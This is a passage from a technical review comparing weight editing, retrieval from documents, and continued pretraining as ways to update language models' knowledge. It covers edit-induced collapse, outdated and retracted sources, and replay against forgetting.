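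The two papers seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Ren and colleagues calculate how large a change is relative to the normal signal, and say that a large R does not directly imply failure. Zhang and colleagues measure the effect on the model's performance, so their result is the better guide to why models collapse.

Some of Ren and colleagues' own data also suggests this. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared the ten strongest directions before and after ROME edits, on a scale where 1 means unchanged. Similarity was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, closely matching the fall in ROME's reliability. It was still 0.96 after AlphaEdit's full sequence of edits.

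Zhang and colleagues' remedy, REVIVE, works with any editor that changes the weights. It splits each update into parts that link one input direction to one output direction, and deletes every part in which either direction is a protected strong one. AlphaEdit instead protects the directions that the keys of stored facts use, whether or not these are strong directions of the matrix. MEMIT with REVIVE scored 83.5% for reliability after 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, made in batches of 100. The experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and up to 20,000 edits.

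### Keeping the weights from growing

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to a feedback loop. ROME and its successors search for each new value vector using the model with all earlier edits in place. Those edits have usually increased the norm of the weight matrix, so the search returns a longer vector. Writing this vector into the matrix increases the norm further.

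The size of a matrix, ‖W‖², is the sum of the squares of its numbers. For the simplest form of the ROME update, in which C is the identity matrix, each edit changes the size by:

‖W′‖² − ‖W‖² = (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

In the two-number example used earlier to explain ROME, W has size 2, and the key and the old value are both (1, 0). If the search returns (0, 1) as the new value, which is as long as the old one, W stays at size 2. If it returns (0, 2), the size rises to 5.

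Liu and colleagues found that the new values lengthen faster than the old ones as W grows, so W grows roughly exponentially. For example, if each edit added 0.1% to the matrix's size, it would reach 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and about 54 times after 4,000.

Their fix, norm anchoring, takes one line of code. Before editing starts, they make trial edits for 1,000 facts on the original model and calculate the typical length, τ, of the new value vectors. From then on, they rescale every new value to that length:

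v_new ← τ × v_new / ‖v_new‖

In the example, rescaling would turn (0, 2) back into (0, 1). The vector keeps its direction, which determines what the edit does, and the matrix can no longer grow without limit. The rescaling made almost no difference to the success of single edits.

Liu and colleagues then made all 20,877 CounterFact edits one by one. They counted a model as collapsed when its combined score for reliability, generalization and locality fell to 60% or below. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT collapsed after 400 edits and AlphaEdit after 4,000. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit lasted about 17,000 edits. AlphaEdit with norm anchoring never collapsed on either model. With this method, Llama-3-8B also kept most of its performance on GLUE, whereas with the earlier methods its performance dropped to near zero within about 4,000 edits.

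This is strong evidence against the claim that editing must eventually destroy a model, but side effects remained. On Llama-3-8B, the score for similar subjects that the edits should not have affected fell from 89.8% to 60.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The combined score is also based on comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers, and editing methods do much worse when a model has to write its own. On questions that require more than one step, accuracy after 3,000 edits was 17.5%, compared with 0.04% for AlphaEdit without anchoring. Even 17.5% would still leave most consequences of an edit out of date.

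Liu and colleagues also ran a test with real changes from Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. After 32,541 edits, the anchored model answered 80.5% of the edited questions correctly and 68.7% of the reworded ones.

### How editing affects the use of documents

An operator could edit the most important facts and use retrieval for the rest, but Ren and colleagues found that retrieval helped less on models they had already edited. With AlphaEdit and SCR together, portability was 26.8%, compared with 46.4% for SCR on the unedited model.

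Anand (2026) examined this problem in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*. In the main experiments, Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion weights, and then asked it 174 questions about subjects that none of the edits involved. The original model had answered all of these questions correctly and confidently. Each question came with a short passage that either agreed with the model's answer or gave a different one. Each conflicting passage was a genuine update, a plain false claim or a claim with unsupported authority.

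For each question and passage, Anand calculated:

M = ln P(different answer) − ln P(model's original answer)

If the passage makes the different answer three times as probable as the original, M is ln 3, or about 1.1, and if it makes the different answer a third as probable, M is −1.1. In an unedited model, M varies widely from fact to fact because some answers are much easier to overturn than others. After 1,000 edits with a gently tuned LoRA, the spread of M for plain false claims was 36% smaller.

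Anand also tested whether M still separated right decisions from wrong ones, because a smaller spread is not harmful in itself. An operator could let a model answer only when M is far from zero and send the other questions to a person. Anand ranked the decisions by M's distance from zero, largest first, calculated the error rate among the top-ranked ones at every cut-off, and averaged the results. The table shows how much this average rose. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Higher perplexity is worse.

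| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6275 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random noise as large as an edited model's changes | 0.6250 | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Strongest random noise | 0.3725 | 26.0 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 MEMIT edits | 0.6050 | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| 1,000 gentle LoRA edits | 0.6275 | 29.0 | 0.107 |

Two of the controls added random noise to the model instead of edits. In the first, random changes to the same layers, as large as the edits, did little harm. In the second, the strongest of five noise levels showed that even a badly damaged model can do better on this measure than an edited one. In another control, Anand ran the whole evaluation without making any edits and got exactly the original results, so the procedure did not create the effect.

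Anand treats the gentle LoRA as the clearest case because its MMLU score did not change. MEMIT seems to be stronger evidence, because it barely affected perplexity and still caused more error than the strongest noise. The LoRA edits nearly tripled perplexity, and noise that raised perplexity almost as much caused most of the same rise in error. The unchanged MMLU score is also less precise than its four decimals suggest. Every score in the paper is a multiple of 0.0025, so the test probably had 400 questions, and a sample that small could miss a real drop of several points.

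A further control trained the model on the same edits with the answers shuffled among the facts. For a more aggressive LoRA, this reproduced all of the narrowing of M after 100 edits, so Anand attributes that narrowing to fine-tuning in general and not to the new facts. There is no such control for the gentle LoRA, but its narrowing may have the same explanation. The cause makes little difference to an operator, since the model handles documents worse either way.

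Anand then tested complete answers. For each question, a search system found one correct document, one outdated document and one written to mislead, and every version of the model received the same three. The original model answered 103 of the 174 questions correctly (59.2%). After 1,000 edits, the model answered 82 correctly (47.1%) with the gentle LoRA and 79 (45.4%) with MEMIT. Real searches would rarely return such an even mix of good and bad documents, so the loss in ordinary use is probably smaller. But an operator who is replacing superseded guidelines will often have both the old and new versions in the collection.

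The LoRA edits typically made the model keep its original answer more often, while the MEMIT edits made it follow the passage more often. An instruction to rely more on documents, or less, would therefore not repair both kinds of damage.

No single layer accounted for the loss either. MEMIT changes five layers, and applying the changes to any one layer alone had almost no effect on the spread of M. Undoing the changes in any one layer recovered only about half of the loss.

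### Broken models with perfect edit scores

Anand tested five combinations of model and editing method, using each method's published settings. After 1,000 edits, three had fallen to about 0.25 on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options: AlphaEdit on Qwen (0.2750), MEMIT on Mistral-7B (0.2425) and the aggressive LoRA on Mistral-7B (0.2125). In all three, edit success was still 1.00 and locality looked normal. A model that no longer works can still get a perfect score on a test that only checks whether the new answer is more probable than the old one.

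The order of the edits mattered greatly. When Anand made the same 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen in three different orders, the MMLU scores were 0.2750, 0.2450 and 0.5175. An operator can't control the order in which facts change, so one successful trial is weak evidence that the next sequence will succeed. Norm anchoring may help. When Liu and colleagues put the hardest edits first, AlphaEdit's combined score on Llama-3-8B after 1,500 edits dropped from 81.8% to 54.7%, but it stayed above 86% with anchoring.

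Liu and colleagues got a much better result for plain AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, with 84.6% edit success after 20,877 edits. The two papers used different software. Anand also estimated C, the matrix that summarises other facts' keys, from 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened AlphaEdit's protection. But even Anand's broken models had perfect edit success, so the 84.6% does not show that Liu's model was still sound.

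### What happens after the last edit

These experiments don't show whether the newer editors also preserve a model's use of documents. Liu and colleagues did not test it, and Zhang and colleagues mainly measured editing success and GLUE performance. Anand's test would suit both methods well, because it detected harm in models whose general test scores had hardly changed. The four papers also include no models with more than 14 billion weights, and larger ones might have more room for edits.

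Developers also fine-tune their models, for instance to change their style or add a skill. Ren and colleagues, Anand, and Liu and colleagues all tested their models straight after editing, without further fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the edits would survive it. Some edits would probably be lost, because a ROME edit works only while the subject's name still produces nearly the same key, and training the earlier layers would change that key. A light LoRA on an unrelated subject might do no harm, but an operator should keep the test questions for every edit and repeat them after each round of fine-tuning.

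## Answering from retrieved documents

Retrieval augmentation doesn't change the model's weights, so an update can't damage them. But each answer depends on a search finding the right document and the model using it properly.

### From a document to an answer

*Configurable Semantic Chunking for Biomedical Information Extraction in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the usual design as two stages, in which a retriever finds relevant passages and a generator (the language model) writes an answer based on them. Most of the preparation happens before anyone asks a question.

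Software first splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long. A cut in the wrong place can separate a recommendation from its conditions. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that answers questions about Chinese government rules. The system cuts documents only between their numbered articles, so a passage can't mix text from two articles with different effective dates.

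The software then indexes the passages. A keyword index records which words each passage contains, and its ranking formula gives rare words more weight than common ones. An embedding index uses a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the network turns it into a vector too, and the system compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d:

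similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q · d is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Many systems pass the best matches to a re-ranker, a slower model that processes the question and each passage together and scores how well they fit. The top few passages, perhaps five or ten, go into the language model's input with the question and instructions. The model then writes its answer, ideally with a citation for each claim.

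### What an update involves

To update the answers, the operator adds, replaces or deletes a document and re-indexes its passages. Ren and colleagues compared this with editing the weights and found it much quicker. If the new document turns out to be wrong, the operator can restore the old one, and the search results go back to what they were.

Retrieval also lets users trace an answer to its source text, which a model doesn't have when it answers from its weights. The system in *AI Co-Scientist for Knowledge Synthesis in Medical Contexts* (2026) shows users the retrieved passages and a citation for each sentence, so an expert can check its claims.

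Adding a document can still have side effects. The input has room for only a few passages, so a long new guideline might push out a passage that another question needs. But the operator can compare the search results before and after the change, which is much easier than finding out what an edit to the weights changed.

Deleting the old version of a document may be a mistake. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the example of a doctor accused of negligence. A system that used only the newest sources would judge the doctor by knowledge that was not available at the time of the treatment. Superseded documents have to stay in the collection if the system is to answer questions about the past, but the search may then return them for questions about the present.

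### Old documents beside new ones

Similarity search is poor at telling two versions of a document apart. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Suppose the question's vector is (0.6, 0.8), the old version's is (0.80, 0.60) and the new version's is (0.78, 0.63). The question's similarity is 0.96 to the old version and 0.97 to the new one, and a slightly different wording could easily reverse the order.

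In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens and how it affects the answers. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June 2024 onwards and wrote 96,124 questions about facts that had changed. An ordinary keyword search over both current and earlier versions of the articles put a current document in its top five results for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%.

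They then gave three models a passage with the correct answer, along with other passages. This table compares two cases in which each model received three passages. The figures are percentages of answers, and the model expressed uncertainty in the rest.

| Model | Correct passage and two unhelpful ones: right | Wrong | Correct, outdated and unhelpful passage: right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
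| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0 | 4.3 | 81.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4 | 4.9 | 66.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2 | 4.1 | 54.5 | 19.9 |

Replacing one unhelpful passage with an outdated one roughly tripled the largest model's wrong answers and harmed the smaller models more, even though the input included the current date, the date of every passage, and an instruction to prefer recent information. The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the better order differed between models. Llama-3.1-70B was 88.4% accurate with the newest passages first and 73.5% with the oldest first, while Qwen2.5-7B was 41.4% accurate with the newest first and 63.9% with the oldest first.

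The models in this test date from 2024, but the effect persists. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing an unrelated statement with an obsolete one of equal size made both tested models less accurate, and every answer that became wrong gave the old value.

An outdated document can also cause a model to get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly without any document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 reversals of official advice in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. One concerns the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly on its own, added one outdated document, and counted how many answers became wrong.

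When simply given a medical document with its year, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and a Qwen model changed 37%. When the models were also told to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures were 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but after receiving a single outdated document, it changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers to wrong ones.

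The figures obtained with the instruction partly measure whether the models followed it. The documents were also only a line long, with no newer version beside them. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to ordinary retrieval. But operators often tell a model to rely on its documents, and that instruction applies to old documents as well as new ones.

### Retracted papers in chatbots' answers

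Journals retract papers that turn out to contain serious errors or fraud. A retracted paper usually stays online, and copies elsewhere may carry no warning.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2025 test of nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles. The researchers asked each tool for an overview of the topic, the relevant articles and a summary of the retracted one, and then whether and why the journal had retracted it. In the overviews and lists of articles, Microsoft Copilot included the retracted article without a warning least often, in 2 of 15 cases, and SciSpace most often, in 8. ChatGPT 5 did best overall, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles, while the three tools sold specifically for research did so for none. The researchers suggest that some of these tools rely on databases that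 are not regularly synchronised with sources such as PubMed.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three models which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers, and Grok 3 based 69 on them. Naming the paper was a reasonable answer to the question, but the user also needed to know that it had been retracted. ChatGPT mentioned the retraction in fewer than two-thirds of those answers and Grok in fewer than half. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper but invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers.

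These products have changed since 2025, but the problem still occurs. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal reported in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* that they had asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT called one study "the most directly relevant" and did not mention that its journal had retracted it in 2017.

A model's memory doesn't help much in identifying retracted articles. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 well-known retracted articles. The models answered that the article had not been retracted 82% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. The training data may explain this. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers, contains about 12,000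 retracted ones. For 79% of a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Looking up a paper's status works far better. In the same study, OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, marked 392 of 397 retracted papers as retracted. An operator can therefore check every paper before adding it to a collection. The operator has to repeat the check regularly, because a journal may retract a paper years later.

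### When the search misses the right passage

A document that overrides another often uses different words. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), a user asks whether a software flaw has a fix. The notice announcing the fix uses terms like "release" and "fixed in version 4.17.12", while the question and the original warning both describe the vulnerability. The notice ranks 420th out of 2,300 documents by similarity to the question, so the system finds the warning but misses the notice, and answers that no fix exists. A notice withdrawing a medical recommendation could be just as hard to find if it reads only "section 4.2 no longer applies".

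Returning more results helps only up to a point. Ouyang and colleagues found that keyword search missed the current document for 4.5% of questions even when it returned 50 documents. A miss does less harm if the model then answers "I don't know." In their tests, the models gave fewer harmful answers when the search found neither the correct passage nor an outdated one, but often gave confident wrong answers when it found only the outdated one.

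Retrieval may also add little to what a model learned in training. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) combined four search methods with four document collections for biomedical questions and found only modest gains. It did not re-rank the passages or search again after a poor first result, and stronger models might make better use of the documents. Still, its results fit those from TempoMed-Bench, where search tools made little difference on questions about current guidelines.

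### When memory and passage disagree

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of conflict: between a passage and the model's weights, between two passages, and within the weights, where different wordings of a question produce different answers. Adding a new guideline creates a conflict with the weights if the model learned the old advice in training, and a conflict between passages if the old guideline is still in the collection.

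A model given a single current passage usually follows it over what it learned in training. Ahmed and colleagues found that four Llama and Qwen models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. But in many of those trials the document agreed with an answer the model could already give, so these rates overstate how often a document changes a model's answer.

A model is less likely to follow a retrieved passage when its own answer has already come up, for instance because it gave that answer earlier in the conversation. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) studied this situation in five models. Llama followed the passage 84.6% of the time for the facts it was least certain of, but only 53.8% for those it was most certain of. All five models followed the passage less often when the fact was about a well-known subject. Searching before the model answers is therefore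 probably safer than checking its answer afterwards.

The same paper also reports that when passages conflict, models tend to prefer the one that agrees with their training. After a recent change, that is usually the outdated one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* may overstate this problem, because the updates it used were invented and often contradicted well-known facts. Editing a model's weights can make the problem worse, since Anand found that such edits impair the model's ability to tell good documents from bad.

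### Using only part of the new text

Even if the search finds the right passage and the model accepts it, the answer may leave out part of what changed. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, using ChronoEvo, a set of changed recommendations. They searched the guideline histories behind TempoMed-Bench for pairs in which the later document clearly revised the earlier one, and had the full text of both versions for 379 pairs. GPT-5 extracted 1,849 changes from these pairs and kept 1,709 after checking each one against the texts.

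ChronoEvo includes many changes that TempoMed-Bench left out, such as 541 new recommendations and 149 changes in strength or certainty. The rest include changes to diagnosis (177), procedures (164), doses or schedules (152), numerical or other thresholds (116) and the group of patients covered (169).

In the main test, each model received the old recommendation, the relevant text from the new guideline and the years of both, and had to write the updated recommendation. The models did not have to search for the text, so the test shows how they perform when retrieval has worked perfectly. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the change (reflected its general direction), was clinically correct, and fully incorporated the change (included every clinically important part). The table shows percentages, and the gap is recognition minus full incorporation, in percentage points.

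| Model | Recognised | Fully incorporated | Gap | Clinically correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 77.9 | 20.1 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1 | 76.5 | 20.6 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 75.9 | 21.3 | 89.2 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 67.5 | 26.4 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 63.2 | 30.8 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.3 | 62.3 | 29.0 | 82.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1 | 60.4 | 33.7 | 82.6 |
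| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1 | 59.6 | 34.5 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8 | 58.2 | 31.6 | 78.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 91.9 | 57.7 | 34.2 | 80.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5 | 55.1 | 37.4 | 86.0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 88.9 | 53.8 | 35.1 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 50.7 | 36.7 | 74.0 |

About one in twelve of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers was clinically incorrect, even though its input contained the relevant text. Larger models in the same family usually did better on all three measures, but none closed the gap by a statistically significant amount. The MedGemma results show that medical training didn't close it either.

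Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's rate of full incorporation ranged across types of change from 41.1%, when one recommendation replaced another, to 72.0%, when the new guideline removed one. The model recognised that the advice had changed in 94.5% of replacements, but its answers often misstated or omitted some of the new advice. The differences across all 12 types could be due to chance (P = 0.068), but the difference between replacements and removals remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

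The type of change had a clearer effect on whether superseded advice remained in the answer. Old advice remained for 10.7% of changes in strength or certainty, 10.6% of changes that extended a recommendation to more patients and 9.2% of those that restricted it to fewer, but only 3.0% of additions. Additions have an advantage because there is little old advice to keep. The result still matters for living guidelines, where an update may consist only of changing "suggest" to "recommend".

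Some of the incompleteness may come from the test, because the instructions asked for a direct and concise recommendation and Qwen3-4B could write no more than 256 tokens. Answers were much less likely to be complete when the new recommendation was longer, which is consistent with the model leaving out details to save space. GPT-5 extracted the changes, checked them and judged the answers, so its errors could affect every stage. But the gap was almost the same (31.4 points) when GPT-5.6 Sol judged the Qwen3-4B answers instead.

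Two surgeons also assessed 300 of the answers without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. They found that 277 recognised the change (92.3%), 238 were clinically correct (79.3%) and 156 fully incorporated the change (52.0%). GPT-5's figure for the last measure was higher, at 57.3%. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically incorrect. The other 83 omitted something but still agreed with the new guideline, so an incomplete answer is not always dangerous. The sample contained extra cases of some difficult types, so these percentages don't apply to the whole set.

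Finally, the researchers told Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority over the old recommendation. Clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, and answers that kept outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%. Answers that fully incorporated the new evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be chance. The instruction reduced outdated advice but did not make the model include the conditions it had been leaving out.

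### Dates, status and filters

The simplest defence against old documents is to rank newer ones higher. One common method multiplies a document's score by a weight that falls with its age, a:

weight = exp( −a² / (2σ²) )

The operator chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls. If σ is one year, a one-year-old document keeps 61% of its score and a two-year-old document keeps 14%. This also penalises correct documents that nobody has needed to revise. When Ouyang and colleagues used a weighting of this shape, the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%.

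Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that combined relevance with recency, using sets of one current and two outdated documents. With the re-ranker, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when the documents had no dates, and wrong dates could make the re-ranker favour the outdated documents.

A publication date is only a rough guide to whether a statement still holds. As *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out, a document from 2023 may discuss events of 2020, while a fact stated in 2018 may remain true until 2022. What the system needs to know is the period in which each statement applies. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) stores this in three fields: the date from which a fact is valid, the date on which it stops being valid, and the fact that supersedes it. If t is the date that the question concerns,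 the filter keeps a passage only when:

valid from ≤ t < valid to

For the Spanish rectal cancer guideline, the filter would return the 2025 advice to a patient asking today and the 2021 advice to a lawyer asking about a treatment given in 2023. For this to work, each passage needs its own dates. Living guidelines suit the method well because each recommendation already has its own date.

Some of the evidence for filters is encouraging. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that VersionRAG, which tracks document versions, correctly answered 90% of a set of version-related questions, compared with 58% for plain retrieval. Wang and colleagues compared their own product with Google's Gemini File Search on 200 questions and about 73,000 government documents. Their system discards documents that are not in force, or that apply to another place or group of people,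 before it ranks the rest. It scored 97.7 out of 100, and Google's scored 88.1.

That comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the filters, because the two systems also use different language models and indexes. Eight of Google's zero scores were for empty answers or answers without citations. Without those, its average is about 92. The published examples of its errors are wrong sums and percentages, and the paper does not attribute them to old versions.

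Filters can remove the only correct document if its date is wrong. Wang and colleagues' system excludes a document only when it has high confidence in the relevant field, and otherwise just lowers the document's rank. If too little evidence remains, the system relaxes the filters one at a time, and if that fails it declines to answer. Missing dates can also let outdated facts through. *post-graph-rag* (2026) treats a fact without dates as valid at all times, so an outdated fact passes every date filter until it is marked as superseded by a newer one.

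### Retiring old text and informing the user

When a new version of a passage arrives, an operator can change the old version's status field to exclude it from ordinary searches while keeping it for questions about the past, without re-indexing the text. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) warns that marking a record as invalid does not by itself prevent its use. The search has to check the mark each time it reads the record, so an operator should test whether retired passages still turn up.

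Merging old and new passages to save space is riskier. An early version of the system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* merged facts that looked nearly identical. It did worse than plain retrieval on facts that had not changed, because merging discarded details needed to answer later questions.

If an old passage does reach the model, a label showing when its advice stopped applying can help. For 50 of their reversals, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document twice, once with a date when the advice still applied and once with a later date. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the input also included the date the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when that date was given in a sentence and in all 50 when it was given in a small table. Smaller models improved less,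 and all the models only had to choose between two answers, which is easier than writing one. Still, the label takes almost no work to add, since software can write "superseded in 2025" into the passage from the same field that the filter uses.

Users can catch some of the remaining errors if they can see what an answer is based on. Wang and colleagues' system marks the source of each claim and tells readers to consult the original text. But citations alone are not enough. In their comparison, seven of Google's answers were wrong even though they cited 13 documents on average. Few users would open 13 documents, but many might notice a date beside the answer. None of these studies measured whether users notice such a date or whether it changes their decisions. An operator could also follow living reviews in showing two dates, one for the source and one for the last check that it was still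 in force.

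## Retraining and continued pretraining

Retrieval leaves superseded advice in the model's weights, and the model may repeat it whenever the search fails. A developer can instead train the model on newer text, but this also changes many weights that have nothing to do with the superseded advice.

### Three kinds of training

In full retraining, the developer starts from random weights and trains a new model on old and new text together. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra this way. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model. Its training data includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some of it from web pages that OpenAI collected between about March 2013 and May 2026.

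Continued pretraining needs far less text because it starts from a model that already works. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six models, mostly with 6 billion tokens of newer web text, on one machine with eight graphics processors. One of the six, Llama-3.1-8B, was originally trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 2,500 times as many.

Fine-tuning uses even less data. One experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used 16,000 short questions with answers.

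| Method | Starting point | Training data | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full retraining | Random weights | The whole collection, old and new | Everything, including the model's size and design |
| Continued pretraining | A trained model | Billions of tokens of newer text, often with some older text | Facts and language on many subjects |
| Fine-tuning | A trained model | Thousands of chosen examples | How the model responds, and the facts in the examples |

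Only full retraining lets a developer leave a document out altogether, because the other two methods start from weights already trained on it.

Pretraining is only the first stage in making a chatbot. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two later stages: fine-tuning on instructions, and training on people's preferences between answers. A developer who continues pretraining the original model has to repeat both. Training the finished chatbot directly is quicker but can damage what the later stages taught it.

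### How often developers refresh their models

Anthropic says the training data for recent Claude models ends in July 2025, August 2025 or January 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a cutoff of May 2026 for Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic gives June 2026 for all four of its current models. Successive cutoffs are one to five months apart. The dates alone don't show whether Anthropic retrained a model from scratch or continued training an earlier one.

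After the training cutoff, users wait months for the release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9, more than four months later. GPT-6 Astra reached the European market on September 3, 2026, four months after its cutoff.

The two delays add up. A change to a guideline recommendation in February 2026 would have come too late for Fable 5. The next Fable model, 5.1, came out on September 1, so users would have waited about seven months for a model that could have the new advice in its weights. A living review with monthly searches would normally find new evidence within a month.

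### Forgetting and replay

If an update contains only new text, the training doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at the old text, so the model may lose earlier knowledge or skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing older training data into the update.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) demonstrated both forgetting and its prevention by replay on a tiny model with 2 million weights. They taught it to add numbers, then reverse digits, then sort digits, and finally do a variant of addition. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. With replay, it forgot nothing. Before each new task, the researchers had the model generate examples of the earlier ones, so they did not have to store the old examples.

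The same idea worked on a small Llama chatbot. It wrote text that resembled its pretraining data when given only the marker that opens a document. Marek and colleagues then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and penalised any change in its predictions on the text it had generated. The penalty almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of general knowledge.

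Self-generated replay is better suited to teaching new skills than to updating facts. A model that learned the 2021 advice on rectal cancer will generate text that agrees with it, and replaying that text could preserve the old advice along with everything else. In the experiments, models learned mathematics, Spanish and Verilog, so this problem did not arise.

Replay also can't help much if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two 6-million-weight models, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. The first could improve its Spanish without losing English, but in the second, any gain in one language came with a loss in the other. Small models are cheap to run, so developers often train them for a very long time, which may make them the hardest models to update.

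### Eleven years of monthly updates

How much replay a model needs depends on how often it is updated and on what subject. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *TiC-LM*. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion weights on 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024, as if each month's web pages had just appeared.

Their replay rule divides each month's token budget, B. In month t, a share a goes to the new month's text, and the t − 1 earlier months split the rest equally:

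new month: aB

each earlier month: (1 − a)B / (t − 1)

With a = 1/2 and t = 60, the new month gets half the budget and each of the 59 earlier months gets 1/118 of it. In the smaller training runs, the budget B was just under a billion tokens, so the new month would get about 490 million and each earlier month about 8 million.

These small shares add up. Month s gets half a budget when it is new and a little more in every later round, so by month T its total is:

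(B/2) × [1 + 1/s + 1/(s + 1) + … + 1/(T − 1)]

By month 114, text from the second month has received 2.65 monthly training budgets, text from month 60 has received 0.82 and text from the newest month has received 0.5. Although the newest month always gets half of the current round, the model has trained on about five times as much text from the second month as from the newest. The newest text has the advantage of coming last, but the rule, which was designed to prevent forgetting, also gives old text more weight in total.

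Li and colleagues compared monthly updating with a series of seven models retrained from scratch about every two years. The next table shows results for models with 3 billion weights. Each figure is the natural logarithm of a model's perplexity minus that of a model retrained on all the data up to July 2024. Lower is better, and 0.082 means perplexity was about 8.5% higher than the retrained model's. The last four rows use material from about the same date as the model.

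| Test material | No replay | Half replay (a = 1/2) | Equal shares for all months (a = 1/t) | Retraining every two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web text from earlier months | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 | −0.003 |
| Web text from the newest month | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| Manual for NumPy, an older programming library | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
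| Stack Overflow, a programming forum | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| Manual for PyTorch, a newer programming library | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |

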